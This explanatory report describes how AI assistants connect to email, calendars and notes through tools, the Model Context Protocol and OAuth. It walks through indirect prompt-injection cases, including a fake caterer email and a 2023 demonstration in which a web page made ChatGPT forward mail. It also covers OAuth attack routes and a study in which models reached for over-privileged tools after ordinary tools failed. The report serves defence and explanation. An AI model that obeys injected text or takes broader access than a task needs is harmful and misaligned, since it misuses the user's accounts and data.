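# Connecting language models to personal apps and automation services: how access works and what can go wrong

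## What happens when a language model is connected to personal apps?

A language model produces text, so it cannot open an inbox, move a calendar entry or save a file on its own. Since 2023 the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar products have put software around their models that carries out such actions when the model outputs a request for them. Someone who links an email account and a calendar to one of these products can ask it to find the plumber's message and book the visit, which then appears in the calendar.

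In this report, an *assistant* is a product's language model plus the software that acts on the model's output. A *tool* is one operation the software can perform, such as searching email, and a *tool call* is the model's structured request for that operation. A *connector* bundles the tools for one outside service. Vendors have also called connectors plugins, actions, extensions, integrations and apps, and OpenAI changed its name for them twice within eight months. An *automation service*, such as Zapier, IFTTT, Make or n8n, runs an action in one app when something happens in another, such as saving an invoice to a folder whenever one arrives by email.

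Connecting a language model to personal apps creates a security problem that ordinary apps mostly do not have. The assistant reads text that strangers wrote, and it also has the user's permission to see private material and act on it.

Consider one user, Ruth, who has connected an assistant to five services. Other people can get text into nearly all of them.

| Ruth's service | What the assistant can do there | Who else can put text there |
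|---|---|---|
| Email | Search, read, draft and send | Anyone who has her address |
| Shared calendar | Read, create and move events | Colleagues, and outsiders who send invitations |
| Notes app | Search and edit pages | People she shares pages with, and the authors of web pages she clips |
| Task list | Read, add and complete tasks | Nobody directly |
| Automation service | Start routines she has set up | Anyone whose message sets off a routine |

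Ruth has two routines in the automation service. One copies the subject line of any email she stars into the task list, so the list can contain text written by other people. The other posts her completed tasks to a team chat.

### One request, step by step

On a Tuesday, Ruth asks the assistant to move tomorrow's meeting with Daniel to Thursday at three and add a task to send him the agenda.

Before the model receives that sentence, the software gathers a definition of each available tool. Each definition contains a name, a plain-language description, and a schema, which is a formal list of the inputs the tool accepts. A calendar tool might be called "update event", with a description saying that it changes the time of an existing event and a schema that lists the event's identifier and a new start time as inputs. The description is written for the model to read. *Define tools*, Anthropic's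 guide for developers, ranks detailed descriptions as by far the most important factor in how well tools work and recommends at least three or four sentences for each.

These definitions become part of the model's input. OpenAI's *Function calling* explains that the company's software inserts them into the system message, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. They take up space there, and OpenAI bills for them like any other input. Anthropic likewise builds a single prompt from the tool definitions, the tool settings and the developer's own instructions. OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 tools at the start of a turn, because a long list crowds the input and makes the model less accurate. Its newer models can search for more tools and load them when a task requires them.

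The model then receives Ruth's request. It cannot move the meeting yet because it does not have the event's identifier, so it first outputs a tool call to search the calendar, with tomorrow's date as the input. This call is only text in a fixed format. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model also cannot see the program behind the tool, only the tool's definition and, later, the result.

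The surrounding software reads the tool call and executes it with Ruth's credentials. These are usually an access token, a string that proves she granted access, which the calendar provider issued when she linked her account through a standard called OAuth. OpenAI states in its *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) that it keeps these credentials out of prompts and model inputs, which makes it harder for an attacker to extract them through the model. This helps protect the token from theft but does much less to prevent misuse of the account, since the model can cause the software to use the token without having seen it. The calendar provider receives a valid request on Ruth's behalf, with no indication of who initiated it.

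The provider returns the event, and the software adds it to the conversation as text. The text includes the time, the list of attendees and the description field, where the organiser may have pasted an agenda, a video link or anything else. The software then sends the model the whole conversation, which now consists of Ruth's request, the model's first tool call and the result.

On this second pass, the model has the information it needs and writes two tool calls, one to move the event and one to create the task. The software runs both, though some products first ask the user to confirm any change. The software then sends the conversation to the model a third time, with the results added, and the model writes a short reply saying that the meeting has moved. That reply contains no tool call, so the loop ends. Ruth's one-sentence request took three passes through the model and three tool calls,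 during which she may have seen only a progress message.

Longer jobs work the same way with more turns. For some tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers, and the model can search, read the results and search again several times before anything returns to the developer's application.

### Everything arrives as text

By the third pass, the model's input contains text from at least three sources. Ruth wrote the request, the makers of her connectors wrote the tool descriptions, and the meeting's organiser wrote the event description. All of this text is in one sequence, called the *context* or *context window*.

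Developers' interfaces label which parts of the sequence are standing instructions, which come from the user and which are tool results, though not all in the same way. OpenAI gives tool results their own role in its basic chat format, while Anthropic has developers return them as marked blocks inside a message with the user's role. Vendors train their models to give these parts different weight, but the training produces only a tendency, and the labels are themselves part of the input. Tool results are meant to influence the next tool call, and nothing in the software prevents a sentence inside one from doing so.

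Abi Olvera connected Claude to an email account and asked it to build a spreadsheet of Nobel laureates from hundreds of messages, which it did with some errors. In *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world*, Olvera (2025) points out that such a task puts mail and documents into the context window, where the AI provider could also see them. ChatGPT can fetch this kind of material in two ways. Ordinary apps retrieve it from the service at the time of the request, while "sync" apps copy approved files into an encrypted index ahead of time and refresh it every hour. Either way, the model receives excerpts as text.

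The model also sends text to connected apps. According to OpenAI, an app gets only the information in the specific request that ChatGPT sends it, and has no general access to the user's chats or stored memories. This limit is sensible, but the model writes the request and can draw on anything in its context. A search query, an event title or the body of an email can therefore include a detail from another source.

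### Hosts, clients and servers

Most new connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. Samuel Colvin, a volunteer who helps maintain the protocol's Python software, told Olvera that before MCP, developers building an assistant had to write the code for each tool from scratch. MCP gives all services a standard way to list their tools and accept calls.

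MCP divides the work among three roles. The *host* is the application the user sees, such as Claude's desktop app. It runs the model's side of the conversation and is responsible for permissions and consent. An *MCP server* is the program that offers a service's tools. It may run on the user's own computer, for example to read local files, or on the internet, where it typically serves many people at once. The host connects to each server through a separate *client*, a component it creates to talk to that server alone. If all five of Ruth's services came through MCP, her host would run five clients.

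Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes an exchange in which the client requests a list of the server's tools and the server returns their names, descriptions and schemas. When the model writes a tool call, the host identifies the server that provides that tool, and the client sends that server the tool's name and inputs. The server returns content, which the host adds to the conversation. A server can also notify the host that its list of tools has changed, and the host then normally fetches the new list.

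Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) includes the design principle that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. The full history stays with the host. The services are therefore separate on the network, and the company behind Ruth's notes app does not see her calendar.

The host combines the tools of all connected servers into one registry for the model and puts every result into the same conversation. Text from the notes server cannot reach the calendar server directly, but it can reach the model, and the model can call the calendar. MCP does not address this. According to its documentation, each application decides how to use the model and manage the context.

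The standard has changed a good deal in two years. The original specification, Model Context Protocol's *Architecture*, described a continuing session between client and server. The version of July 28, 2026 drops the session, and each request now carries all the information the server needs to process it. For servers that have to remember something between calls, the announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), recommends issuing a reference that the model returns as an input on the next call. The change makes servers easier to run, but it also means that some information about earlier calls, which the connection used to hold, can now pass through the model's context.

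### From plugins to apps, and back to plugins

OpenAI introduced the first widely used way to connect a language model to personal apps on March 23, 2023, when it announced plugins for ChatGPT (*ChatGPT plugins*, 2023). Twelve companies created the first outside plugins, including Expedia, Slack and Zapier. Zapier's plugin could also reach other services, such as Gmail. The basic design was already in place. A developer wrote a short file describing the plugin once for people and once for the model, and ChatGPT placed the documentation of each enabled plugin in the conversation's context. OpenAI's example plugin managed a to-do list.

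Early on, OpenAI's own testers found that plugins without safeguards could be used for prompt injection and for sending fraudulent email. By June, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had shown that text on a web page could make ChatGPT fetch a user's email through the Zapier plugin and send it out (Willison, 2023).

In November 2023 OpenAI extended the plugin idea to custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users configure themselves. Builders could attach an outside service to a custom GPT as an "action". A year later OpenAI's competitor Anthropic released MCP, an open standard of the kind OpenAI had predicted in its plugin announcement. MCP was first meant to let Claude's desktop app reach local files and simple tools, but OpenAI later adopted it and Microsoft began building it into Windows.

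ChatGPT's own connections were called "connectors" for part of 2025. That autumn, OpenAI added apps with interactive panels inside the chat (OpenAI, *Introducing apps in ChatGPT*, 2025). On December 17, it opened an app directory and began accepting submissions from developers (OpenAI, *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025). The technology site Notebookcheck noted that the name "apps" now replaced "connectors". In July 2026, OpenAI merged the directory with the plugin system of Codex, its coding agent, and renamed it "Plugins", according to Alpic's *In ChatGPT Codex merge, OpenAI combines apps and plugins*.

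The new plugins are larger packages than those of 2023. Each may contain app connections, settings for MCP servers, written guidance for the model, and scripts that run at fixed moments, such as before a tool call. After a plugin is installed, the user or an administrator still has to authorise each service that needs a login before the plugin can access the account.

Language models can now connect to a wide range of personal data. ChatGPT connects to Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Drive, Outlook, SharePoint, Teams, Slack and GitHub, among others. On October 27, 2026, OpenAI added Apple's iCloud Mail and iCloud Calendar on free and paid plans, as Engadget's *ChatGPT can work with your iCloud Mail and Calendar* (2026) reported. The mail plugin can find and read messages, work on drafts and send email, and the calendar plugin can create and edit events, according to Finance.ua's *ChatGPT теперь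 можно подключить к iCloud Mail и Calendar*. Claude's directory listed more than 950 MCP servers by July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), and Claude can work with the task manager Asana, the notes and project app Notion and the payment service Stripe. Google and Microsoft, by contrast, already run the mail, calendar and file services that Gemini and Copilot read. Notion also sells its own assistant.

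Some of these connections let the model act without a new request from the user. According to OpenAI's help page *Plugins in ChatGPT*, certain plugins support events, so ChatGPT can respond when a document changes or someone replies in a thread. According to another OpenAI help page, a conversation can also receive new messages from a Slack channel that the user has told ChatGPT to monitor. Ruth started the loop herself with her request about the meeting, but with events switched on, a message from somebody else can start it under an instruction she gave days earlier.

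### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

*Indirect prompt injection* means placing instructions in content that an assistant will read, such as an email, web page, calendar invitation or shared document, so that the model follows them as if the user had given them. It is called "indirect" because the instructions aren't typed straight into the chat. For example, when Ruth asks for a summary of her unread mail, one email could look like a caterer's quote but include a passage asking the assistant to look up other messages and send them on. Most human assistants would mention such an odd request to her, but a model may treat it as part of the job. This can happen even if Ruth never opens the email herself.

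A *confused deputy* is a program that is tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with the story of a compiler, a program that translates code, which had permission to write to a company's billing file. A user without that permission named the billing file as the place to save some output, and the compiler overwrote it. Ruth's assistant is in a similar position because it can read her mail and the false caterer cannot. If the passage tricks the assistant, every service involved will check Ruth's token, find it valid and carry out the request.

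Injection and the confused deputy problem overlap in this example, but they are different. Injection misdirects a model, while a confused deputy can arise without one, wherever a program fails to keep track of whose authority it is using. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes confused deputy attacks among the threats to servers that people reach over the internet. Such a server may take requests from many users' assistants while having its own access to another service, such as Slack or GitHub. An attacker who gets the server to mix up two of those users doesn't need to write anything for a model to read.

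### What ordinary software keeps apart

An email program separates commands from content. Clicking the delete button runs code, while a request for deletion written in a message is only displayed as text. Some programs have failed to keep the two separate. In the attack known as SQL injection, text that a visitor typed into a web form ran as a command to the site's database. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command.

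A language model has no equivalent of that second channel. Ruth's request and the caterer's email reach it in the same form, and it works out what to do from both. The schemas help only with the model's output, by letting the software check that a tool call is well formed, for instance that the start time is a time and the recipient is an email address. A call that an attacker prompted can pass this check as easily as one that Ruth wanted.

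Ordinary apps also keep services separate, because each has its own login and program. Automation services connect them, but in a traditional routine a person sets the trigger, action and recipient beforehand. An assistant chooses the tools and fills in the inputs while it runs. Jason Keirstead, a security strategist at Simbian, made the same distinction to Olvera, contrasting an AI agent with a bot "that is always doing the same thing every day". He argued that it becomes much harder with an agent to trace who is responsible for an action.

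Forbidding an assistant to act on anything it retrieves would keep it from acting on the caterer's email, but would also prevent a lot of ordinary use. Ruth may well want to say "do what Daniel asks in his last message". Even her simple request about the meeting would fail under a strict version of the rule, because the identifier the assistant needed to move the event came from a search result.

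## How does an assistant gain access to a user's accounts?

Ruth's assistant could move her meeting because it had received an access token when she linked her calendar. To link it, she pressed "Connect", logged in to the provider and clicked "Allow". Those clicks started the OAuth *authorisation-code flow*, the usual procedure for giving an assistant access to an account that its user already has with another service.

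Suppose, for example, that her notes app is Notion, which runs its own MCP server and publishes a step-by-step guide for developers on connecting an assistant to it.

### From "Connect" to an access token

OAuth lets Ruth give the assistant access to her notes without giving it her Notion password. Three programs take part besides her browser. An *authorisation server* logs Ruth in and issues a token, the MCP client holds the token, and the MCP server checks it. The authorisation server may belong to the same company as the MCP server or to a different one.

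The client first sends the MCP server a request with no token. The server rejects it and replies with the address of a short file that names the authorisation server. The client then fetches a second file from the authorisation server, which lists the addresses for logging in and collecting tokens. Dissanayaka (2026) stresses in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* that the client doesn't have to guess at any point in this discovery step. A client that had to guess where to ask for permission could send its request to an attacker.

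Next, the client needs an identifier so that the authorisation server can tell which program is making the request. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) allows three ways to get one. The assistant's vendor can arrange it with the service in advance, or publish a file describing the client at a web address it controls, which then serves as the identifier. The client can also register itself on the spot, an older method that the standard now keeps only for compatibility. This method is still widespread. Zhou and colleagues found 2,428 OAuth-enabled MCP servers on the internet, of which 1,118 advertised it. A published file shows who controls the web address but not whether the program is trustworthy, so the authorisation server still has to decide whether to accept the client.

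The client then opens Ruth's browser at the authorisation server's login page. The link contains the client's identifier, the requested permissions, the address the browser should return to, and the name of the MCP server that will receive the token. It also contains two values that protect the exchange, the state and the PKCE challenge. Ruth logs in and sees a consent page showing the assistant's name and the access it is requesting. In a workplace she may never see this page, because Anthropic lets administrators authorise a connector once for everyone, so Claude is already connected when an employee first logs in.

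If Ruth clicks "Allow", the authorisation server sends her browser back to the return address with a one-time code attached. The client sends this code directly to the authorisation server, which replies with an access token and usually a *refresh token*, which the client can use to get new access tokens later. The client then attaches the access token to every request it makes to the MCP server.

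Using a code keeps the token out of the browser, where web addresses end up in the history, in server logs and sometimes in other programs. A code that leaks this way should work only once, and the client normally redeems it within seconds.

### What the redirect address, the state value and PKCE protect

An attacker who gets the code before the client redeems it may be able to exchange it for a token. OAuth defends against this and related attacks in several ways, at different stages of the flow.

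The *redirect address* in the link determines who receives the code. If attackers could change it, they could send Ruth a genuine Notion login link containing their own address and collect the code once she approved. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore requires the authorisation server to check that the address exactly matches one the client registered beforehand. The address must also either use an encrypted connection or point to the user's own computer, as it often does for desktop apps.

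The *state value* protects against a login that Ruth did not start. An attacker could begin connecting their own Notion account, stop when the code arrives, and get Ruth's browser to open the return link. Her assistant would then finish the attacker's login and might save her notes in the attacker's workspace. To prevent this, the client generates a random value at the start, keeps a copy, and includes it in the login link. The authorisation server returns the value with the code, and the client discards any response whose value does not match its copy. In Notion's sample code the value is 32 random bytes, and the guide recommends discarding it after ten minutes.

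*PKCE*, short for Proof Key for Code Exchange, makes a stolen code useless to anyone except the program that started the flow. The client generates a long random secret, called the verifier, and computes a fingerprint of it:

challenge = BASE64URL(SHA-256(verifier))

SHA-256 is a standard function that is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. BASE64URL writes the result in characters that are safe in a web address. The client puts the challenge in the login link and keeps the verifier secret until it redeems the code, when it sends both the code and the verifier. The authorisation server recomputes the challenge from the verifier and issues a token only if the two challenges match, so someone who saw the link and stole the code could not get a token without the verifier.

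Older web applications instead identified themselves with their own password, called a client secret, which was stored on the company's server. An app on Ruth's laptop cannot keep such a password secret, since anyone with a copy of the app could extract it. The MCP standard requires PKCE because of this problem, which affected clients of all 119 MCP servers that Zhou and colleagues tested closely.

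PKCE proves only that the same program started and finished the login. It doesn't protect Ruth if she approves a malicious program, because that program will have a valid verifier. She or the authorisation server can detect the problem only from the consent page and the redirect address.

Two further checks deal with tokens and codes that reach the wrong server. The client names the intended MCP server when it asks for a token, and that server must reject tokens meant for any other server. Dissanayaka considers naming the server the most important part of the request, because otherwise a server with lax checks would accept a token that another server had received and replayed. The client must also check which authorisation server sent the response, if the response identifies it.

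Some deployed servers omit or weaken these protections, which lets attackers take over a connection without involving the model. Even a flawless flow does not protect against a prompt injection such as the caterer's email, because Ruth approved the program that the email misdirects.

### The second hop

The access token that Ruth's assistant now has works only with Notion's MCP server. Notion warns developers not to send it to the ordinary programming interface that other software uses to read and edit Notion pages. The MCP server uses a different token to reach the notes.

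The MCP server is also a client. Zhou and colleagues, using Notion as their example, describe a second authorisation inside the first, in which the MCP server obtains a Notion token on Ruth's behalf while she is logging in. According to a Notion engineering post, the server stores this token and uses it to call the public interface, and users give the integration the permissions they normally have in the app.

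A request for one of Ruth's pages therefore goes through two checks. The assistant sends its tool call with the first token, and the MCP server confirms that the token is valid and was issued for that server. The MCP server then finds the Notion token for the same connection and uses it to fetch the page. It returns the text to the assistant, which never receives the Notion token.

Forwarding the first token to the underlying service would be easier, but the Model Context Protocol (MCP) forbids it. If every service in a chain passed on the token it received, each would hold a credential it could reuse elsewhere. With separate tokens, someone who steals the assistant's token can use only the tools that the MCP server offers. The second token is more valuable to a thief because it works directly on the underlying service.

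This arrangement is common. Of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, 81 (68%) used a second authorisation to connect to outside platforms or other remote services. Notion runs both the MCP server and the notes app. When a different company runs the MCP server, it holds a token for every customer who connects, and Ruth may know very little about that company.

### Storage, renewal and revocation

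According to Notion's guide, developers should store MCP tokens on the vendor's servers if the assistant runs in a web browser. For a desktop app, they should use the computer's protected password store, such as Keychain on a Mac. Ruth has no practical way to check whether her assistant's developers did this.

Notion's access tokens currently last about eight hours. In *MCP Oauth token expiry*, a thread on the forum of the task manager Asana, a tester reported that Asana's equivalent token lasts about one hour. A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen access token, but it does little to limit the assistant, because the assistant's software uses the refresh token to get a new access token without asking Ruth.

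The refresh token therefore has more effect on how long the connection lasts. Notion allows it a maximum of 180 days after Ruth consents, and then she has to log in again. Each renewal also replaces the refresh token, a practice called *rotation*. If someone uses a refresh token that Notion replaced more than a short time earlier, Notion treats this as evidence of theft and cancels the whole connection, so both the thief and the assistant lose access. This can also happen by accident, for example when two copies of the assistant's software try to renew the same connection at once.

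Ruth can end the connection herself by disconnecting the app in Notion. Logging out of all devices or changing her Notion password cancels her MCP connections in every workspace. In each case the access and refresh tokens stop working, and she has to go through the consent page again to reconnect.

Revoking access stops future requests, but it cannot undo an edit or recall notes that the assistant has already copied into an email. If a third company runs the MCP server, removing the connector from the assistant may delete the assistant's token while the company keeps its own token for Ruth's notes. To be sure of ending the company's access, she would have to revoke it in the notes app.

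### Static keys and local servers

Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live MCP servers reachable over the internet. About 30% used OAuth, 29% used a static token or API key, and 41% exposed their tools without any authentication. A *static token* is a long string that a program uses as a password. The user creates it on the service's website and pastes it into the program, which sends the same token with every request.

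Static tokens are easy to set up, but they don't expire after eight hours, and they aren't rotated in a way that would reveal a theft. Anyone who copies one can generally use it until its owner notices and revokes it. This is why Notion's *Authorization* tells developers never to save one in source code.

It would be natural to assume that OAuth also gives narrower access, but Notion's own options show that this need not be so.

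| Way of connecting to Notion | What the user does | What the connection can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted MCP server, with OAuth | Logs in and approves a consent page | What the user can normally reach in the app |
| Public connection, with OAuth | Approves access and picks pages from a list | The chosen pages and the pages beneath them |
| Internal connection, with a static token | Creates a token and shares pages with the connection by hand | The shared pages |
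| Personal access token, also static | Creates a token | What the user can reach in the selected workspace |

An internal connection with three pages added by Ruth has much narrower access than the hosted MCP server, even though its login method is cruder. The personal access token has the drawbacks of both, because it is static and acts as Ruth without letting her pick which pages it can reach. How a program proves it has permission is separate from how much permission it has, and the MCP standard mostly covers how a program proves it.

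Local MCP servers run on the user's own machine. Under the Model Context Protocol, they should take credentials from the *environment*, meaning settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts, rather than use the protocol's OAuth procedure. For a local notes server, this usually means that Ruth creates a static token and puts it in the assistant's configuration. No additional company stores the token, but she is now running somebody else's program on her computer, and that program may be able to read files unrelated to her notes.

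Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026) reports that the assistant's software must now show the user the exact command and get their consent before it installs or starts a local server. Many users won't be able to judge such a command. Notion describes running its local server as a last resort and no longer actively maintains it. In the server's documentation, Notion acknowledges a "non-zero risk" to workspace data when language models can access it, although the server leaves out some operations, such as deleting databases.

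### Why a grant is wider than the task

OAuth defines how much access a program has through *scopes*, which are named permissions attached to a token. One scope might allow a program to read files and another to change them. Model Context Protocol recommends that a client request only the scopes it needs, starting with those the server lists when it rejects the first request. If the server lists none, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. Servers can also ask for more scopes later, when an operation needs them.

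Even a careful choice of scopes grants broad access, because a scope normally describes a type of operation. Permission to read email covers every message in the mailbox, including future ones. There is no scope for just "the plumber's message about Thursday", because the provider defines its scopes in advance and the user consents to them before giving the assistant a specific task.

Some of this broad access is useful. The assistant has to search the mailbox to find the plumber's message, because the relevant message can't be identified in advance. A separate consent page for every message would limit access more, but few people would put up with it for long. Combining permission to read with permission to send is harder to justify, as is keeping access to the whole mailbox open for months because of a single search.

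In the previous section, Ruth asked to move the meeting with Daniel and add a task to send him the agenda. The access her request needs differs from the access the connections allow.

| Ruth's service | What the request needs | What her grant allows |
|---|---|---|
| Shared calendar | Find one event and change its time | Read, create and move any event |
| Task list | Add one task | Read, add and complete any task |
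| Email | Nothing | Search and read every message, write drafts, and send to anyone |
| Notes app | Nothing | Search and edit any page that she can edit |
| Automation service | Nothing | Start any routine that she has set up |

The request needs one event and one new task. While carrying it out, the assistant can also reach Ruth's whole mailbox and all her notes, because she connected those services for other jobs and the connections stay open. If the calendar event contained an injected instruction, the last column would better show what could go wrong.

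The assistant can do only what both its token and the connector's tools allow. If the token permits deletion but the connector has no tool for it, the model cannot delete anything. However, the tools do not limit an attacker who steals a token that works directly on the service.

Dissanayaka also points out that OAuth records consent once, while an assistant may act on it hundreds of calls later, in ways the user never pictured. The token can show that Ruth allowed the assistant to edit her notes, but OAuth has no way to record whether she wanted this particular edit.

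### What researchers found at IFTTT

Automation services were collecting broad permissions from many people years before language models could use tools. *IFTTT vs. Zapier* (Rahmati, Fernandes and colleagues, 2017) counted 1,051 connections to outside services across the two platforms in September 2016. Both platforms typically obtained OAuth tokens from their users and then started tasks without involving those users again.

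In *Decoupled-IFTTT*, Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues (2017) examined how much access IFTTT was getting, starting with the consent pages. They connected a test account to as many services as they could and recorded the login and consent process for 128 of them. For 122 services, the user could only accept everything or refuse. Four offered detailed control over the data or devices shared, and the other two let users choose how long the permission would last. Of the 128 services, 76 described the requested access adequately, 25 gave vague or incomplete descriptions, and 27 did not describe the data being shared.

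Finding out what the tokens could do was harder because IFTTT's software was closed and 107 of the 128 connections used a scope that was blank or had an uninformative name such as "ifttt". The researchers therefore obtained equivalent tokens for their own test accounts, either by registering an application that requested the same scope as IFTTT or by exploiting weaknesses in a service's login procedure.

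They then called each of 941 functions across 24 services twice, once with a valid token and once with a deliberately broken one. Comparing the two responses helped them tell whether a call had failed because the token lacked permission or because the test data was invalid. Finally, they compared the functions each token gave access to with the triggers and actions that IFTTT offered for that service. They counted a function as necessary if it could plausibly support one of those triggers or actions, so their figures for unnecessary access are lower bounds.

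Eighteen of the 24 services (75%) had given IFTTT access that it did not need. On average, each of those 18 tokens allowed 26 unnecessary functions. For Google Drive, one of the 18 services, IFTTT offered actions to upload a file, create a document, append to a document or add a row to a spreadsheet, but none to delete anything. The permission on the consent page was nonetheless to view and manage the user's files, which included deleting them. Anyone who broke into IFTTT could have deleted each file with a single request.

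The 75% is not an estimate for IFTTT as a whole. The researchers could measure only 69 services in this way and chose 24 of them, including every measurable service that controlled physical devices. However, those 24 accounted for about 80% of the automations built on the 69. The data are from 2016, and services may have narrowed their scopes since.

Fernandes and colleagues could not say in general whether IFTTT or the connected services were to blame, because some services offered only broad scopes and either side could have built the connection. They saw why the design had become popular, since giving each automation its own permission would ordinarily require a separate login for each one. They proposed replacing it with a system that gives each automation its own narrow token while keeping the number of logins down.

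Like IFTTT in 2016, an assistant's vendor or a company that runs an MCP server for other people's apps stores many users' tokens, and a break-in could expose all of them. Unlike an IFTTT automation, an assistant can use excess permissions during an ordinary request if it has a tool for them. An IFTTT automation ran a fixed action, so the excess went unused unless someone compromised the company or its tokens.

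### Do models choose the narrower tool?

Suppose Ruth's assistant has two tools that could answer a question about her calendar. One reads only the calendar, while the other searches her whole workspace, including her email and files. A careful human assistant would probably use the first, but OAuth doesn't require a model to do the same.

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models prefer tools with ordinary privileges when those are enough for the task. They wrote 544 simulated tasks in eight fields, including business, healthcare and software. Each task came with six tools, three with ordinary privileges and three with higher ones. The higher-privileged tools might use administrator powers, skip an approval step or retrieve more data than necessary. Any one of the six was meant to be enough to complete the task. Two language models and then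 two human reviewers checked this, and the team discarded tasks that failed.

In the experiment, an ordinary tool returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, the first time the model called it, and worked on the next attempt. The higher-privileged tools worked immediately. The model had five turns, and the researchers counted a failure if it used a higher-privileged tool before trying every ordinary tool.

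Six of the eleven models failed in more than 30% of tasks. Two small open-weight models had the highest failure rates, Qwen3-8B at 64.9% and LLaMA-3.1-8B at 55.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 all stayed below 10%. Several of these models already have successors, so the ranking will soon be out of date.

The errors strongly affected some models that otherwise behaved well. GPT-5.2 started with a higher-privileged tool in only 5 of the 544 tasks. In 13 tasks it switched to one after trying a single ordinary tool, and in another 35 it switched after trying two. The third ordinary tool would have worked, as would retrying either of the first two.

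These rates measure behaviour in a test designed to tempt the model. In ordinary use, tools don't all fail on the first call, and a person might forgive an assistant for trying a more powerful tool after two failures. None of the eight fields was personal email or calendars, although Yang and colleagues use a calendar question to introduce the problem. The study is better evidence that models can drift towards broader access after a failure than of how often Ruth's assistant would do so.

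General safety training did not reliably reduce models' use of excessive privilege. One method made two small models much more likely to refuse harmful requests, but one model's use of excessive privilege fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%, and the other's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. A written instruction to prefer the least privileged tool reduced the problem, though less so once tools began to fail. Training on this specific behaviour worked better. It cut Qwen3-8B's use of excessive privilege from 64.9% to 27.0% of tasks, with almost no loss on general tests.

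## How can the account connection be attacked without fooling the model?

An attacker who wants Ruth's notes can bypass the model and steal the access token, either by interfering with the login that produces it or by breaking into a company that stores it. The attacker can then make requests directly, so training the model to resist malicious text would not help.

In June 2023 Salt Labs, the research team of the security company Salt Security, found flaws in how the first ChatGPT plugins used OAuth, TechTarget reported. According to an article carried by Vulners, ChatGPT did not check that a user had started a plugin's installation, so an attacker could trick someone into installing a plugin of the attacker's choice and then intercept the data that person shared. OAuth's state value is meant to catch logins that the user did not start.

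PluginLab, a framework for building plugins, did not properly authenticate users during installation. SiliconANGLE (2024) explains that an attacker could submit another person's user ID and receive a code representing that person. One PluginLab plugin, AskTheCode, worked with code stored on GitHub. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker could have taken over a victim's GitHub account through the plugin without the victim clicking anything. Several other plugins did not check the redirect address, so clicking a crafted link could have sent a victim's credentials to an attacker.

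Salt Labs reported the flaws that summer, and the vendors fixed them over the following months. The researchers saw no evidence that anyone had exploited them. When they published in March 2024, OpenAI was about to stop users from starting new conversations with plugins, in favour of custom GPTs. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Research Exposes Security Risks in ChatGPT Plugins* described custom GPTs as posing similar risks.

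### How common the flaws are

MCP servers are easier to count than plugins were because they all answer an opening message in the same way. Zhou and colleagues collected 28,715 candidate addresses from FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for machines reachable over the internet. They sent each address an MCP opening message and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found one that was not an MCP server.

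The researchers examined some of the 3,233 servers (40.55%) that had no authentication, and most of those were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one belonged to a company's customer-management system and was meant for internal use. It let any visitor query more than 5,000 records containing customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The paper does not give the number of servers examined, so readers can't work out what share of the 3,233 is dangerous.

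The researchers then tested logins. They started with the 1,118 OAuth servers that advertised *open registration*, the on-the-spot method that the standard calls dynamic client registration, because registering by hand with each of the other OAuth servers would have taken too long. They removed 387 duplicates, 32 servers that needed no login, 573 that they could not test, and 7 that behaved abnormally, which left 119. More than half of the 573 were behind strict corporate access controls.

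The team used the Copilot assistant in the code editor VS Code as the client and recorded its traffic with each server. Some flaws were visible in the recorded traffic. To find others, the researchers changed part of a request, such as the redirect address, and checked whether the server accepted it. They used their own accounts and did not take over anyone else's. Their software raised 379 alerts, and they confirmed 325 by hand.

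Every one of the 119 servers had at least one flaw.

| Missing check | What an attacker gains | Servers (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the redirect address a new client can register | Can register an address they control | 114 |
| Rejection of logins without strong PKCE | Can use a stolen code without the verifier | 81 |
| Display of the redirect address on the consent page | Can hide where the code will go | 72 |
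| Exact match with the registered redirect address | Can substitute a different address | 28 |
| Proof that the client's identifier was ever registered | Can pose as a familiar app | 12 |
| PKCE on the second login, at the underlying service | Can more easily use a code stolen there | 12 |
| Protection of routing information between the two logins | Can change where the code ends up | 7 |
| Cancellation of a code after its first use | Can use a stolen code again | 6 |
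| An unpredictable state value | Can get a victim's client to complete a forged login | 3 |

These counts add up to 335, ten more than the total of 325 in the paper, which does not explain the difference.

The finding that every server failed depends heavily on how the researchers chose them. They tested only servers that let unknown programs register, and 114 of those failed because they let these programs register any redirect address. The results provide little evidence about the 1,310 OAuth servers that did not advertise open registration, or about servers that don't appear in public search engines. OAuth also had a poor record before MCP. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study, OAuch, in which 97 of 100 login providers left at least one known threat unaddressed.

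### What the missing checks allow

With open registration, an attacker can register a program with a redirect address they control and receive a genuine client identifier. They then send the victim a link to the real service's login page. If the victim logs in and approves, the server sends the code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token. Zhou and colleagues found this flaw in a server that gives coding assistants access to an application's error reports. PKCE does not prevent this attack, because the attacker started the login and has the verifier.

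The study led to nine CVE identifiers, which are entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and seven of them were for this flaw. Several vendors acknowledged or confirmed the reports.

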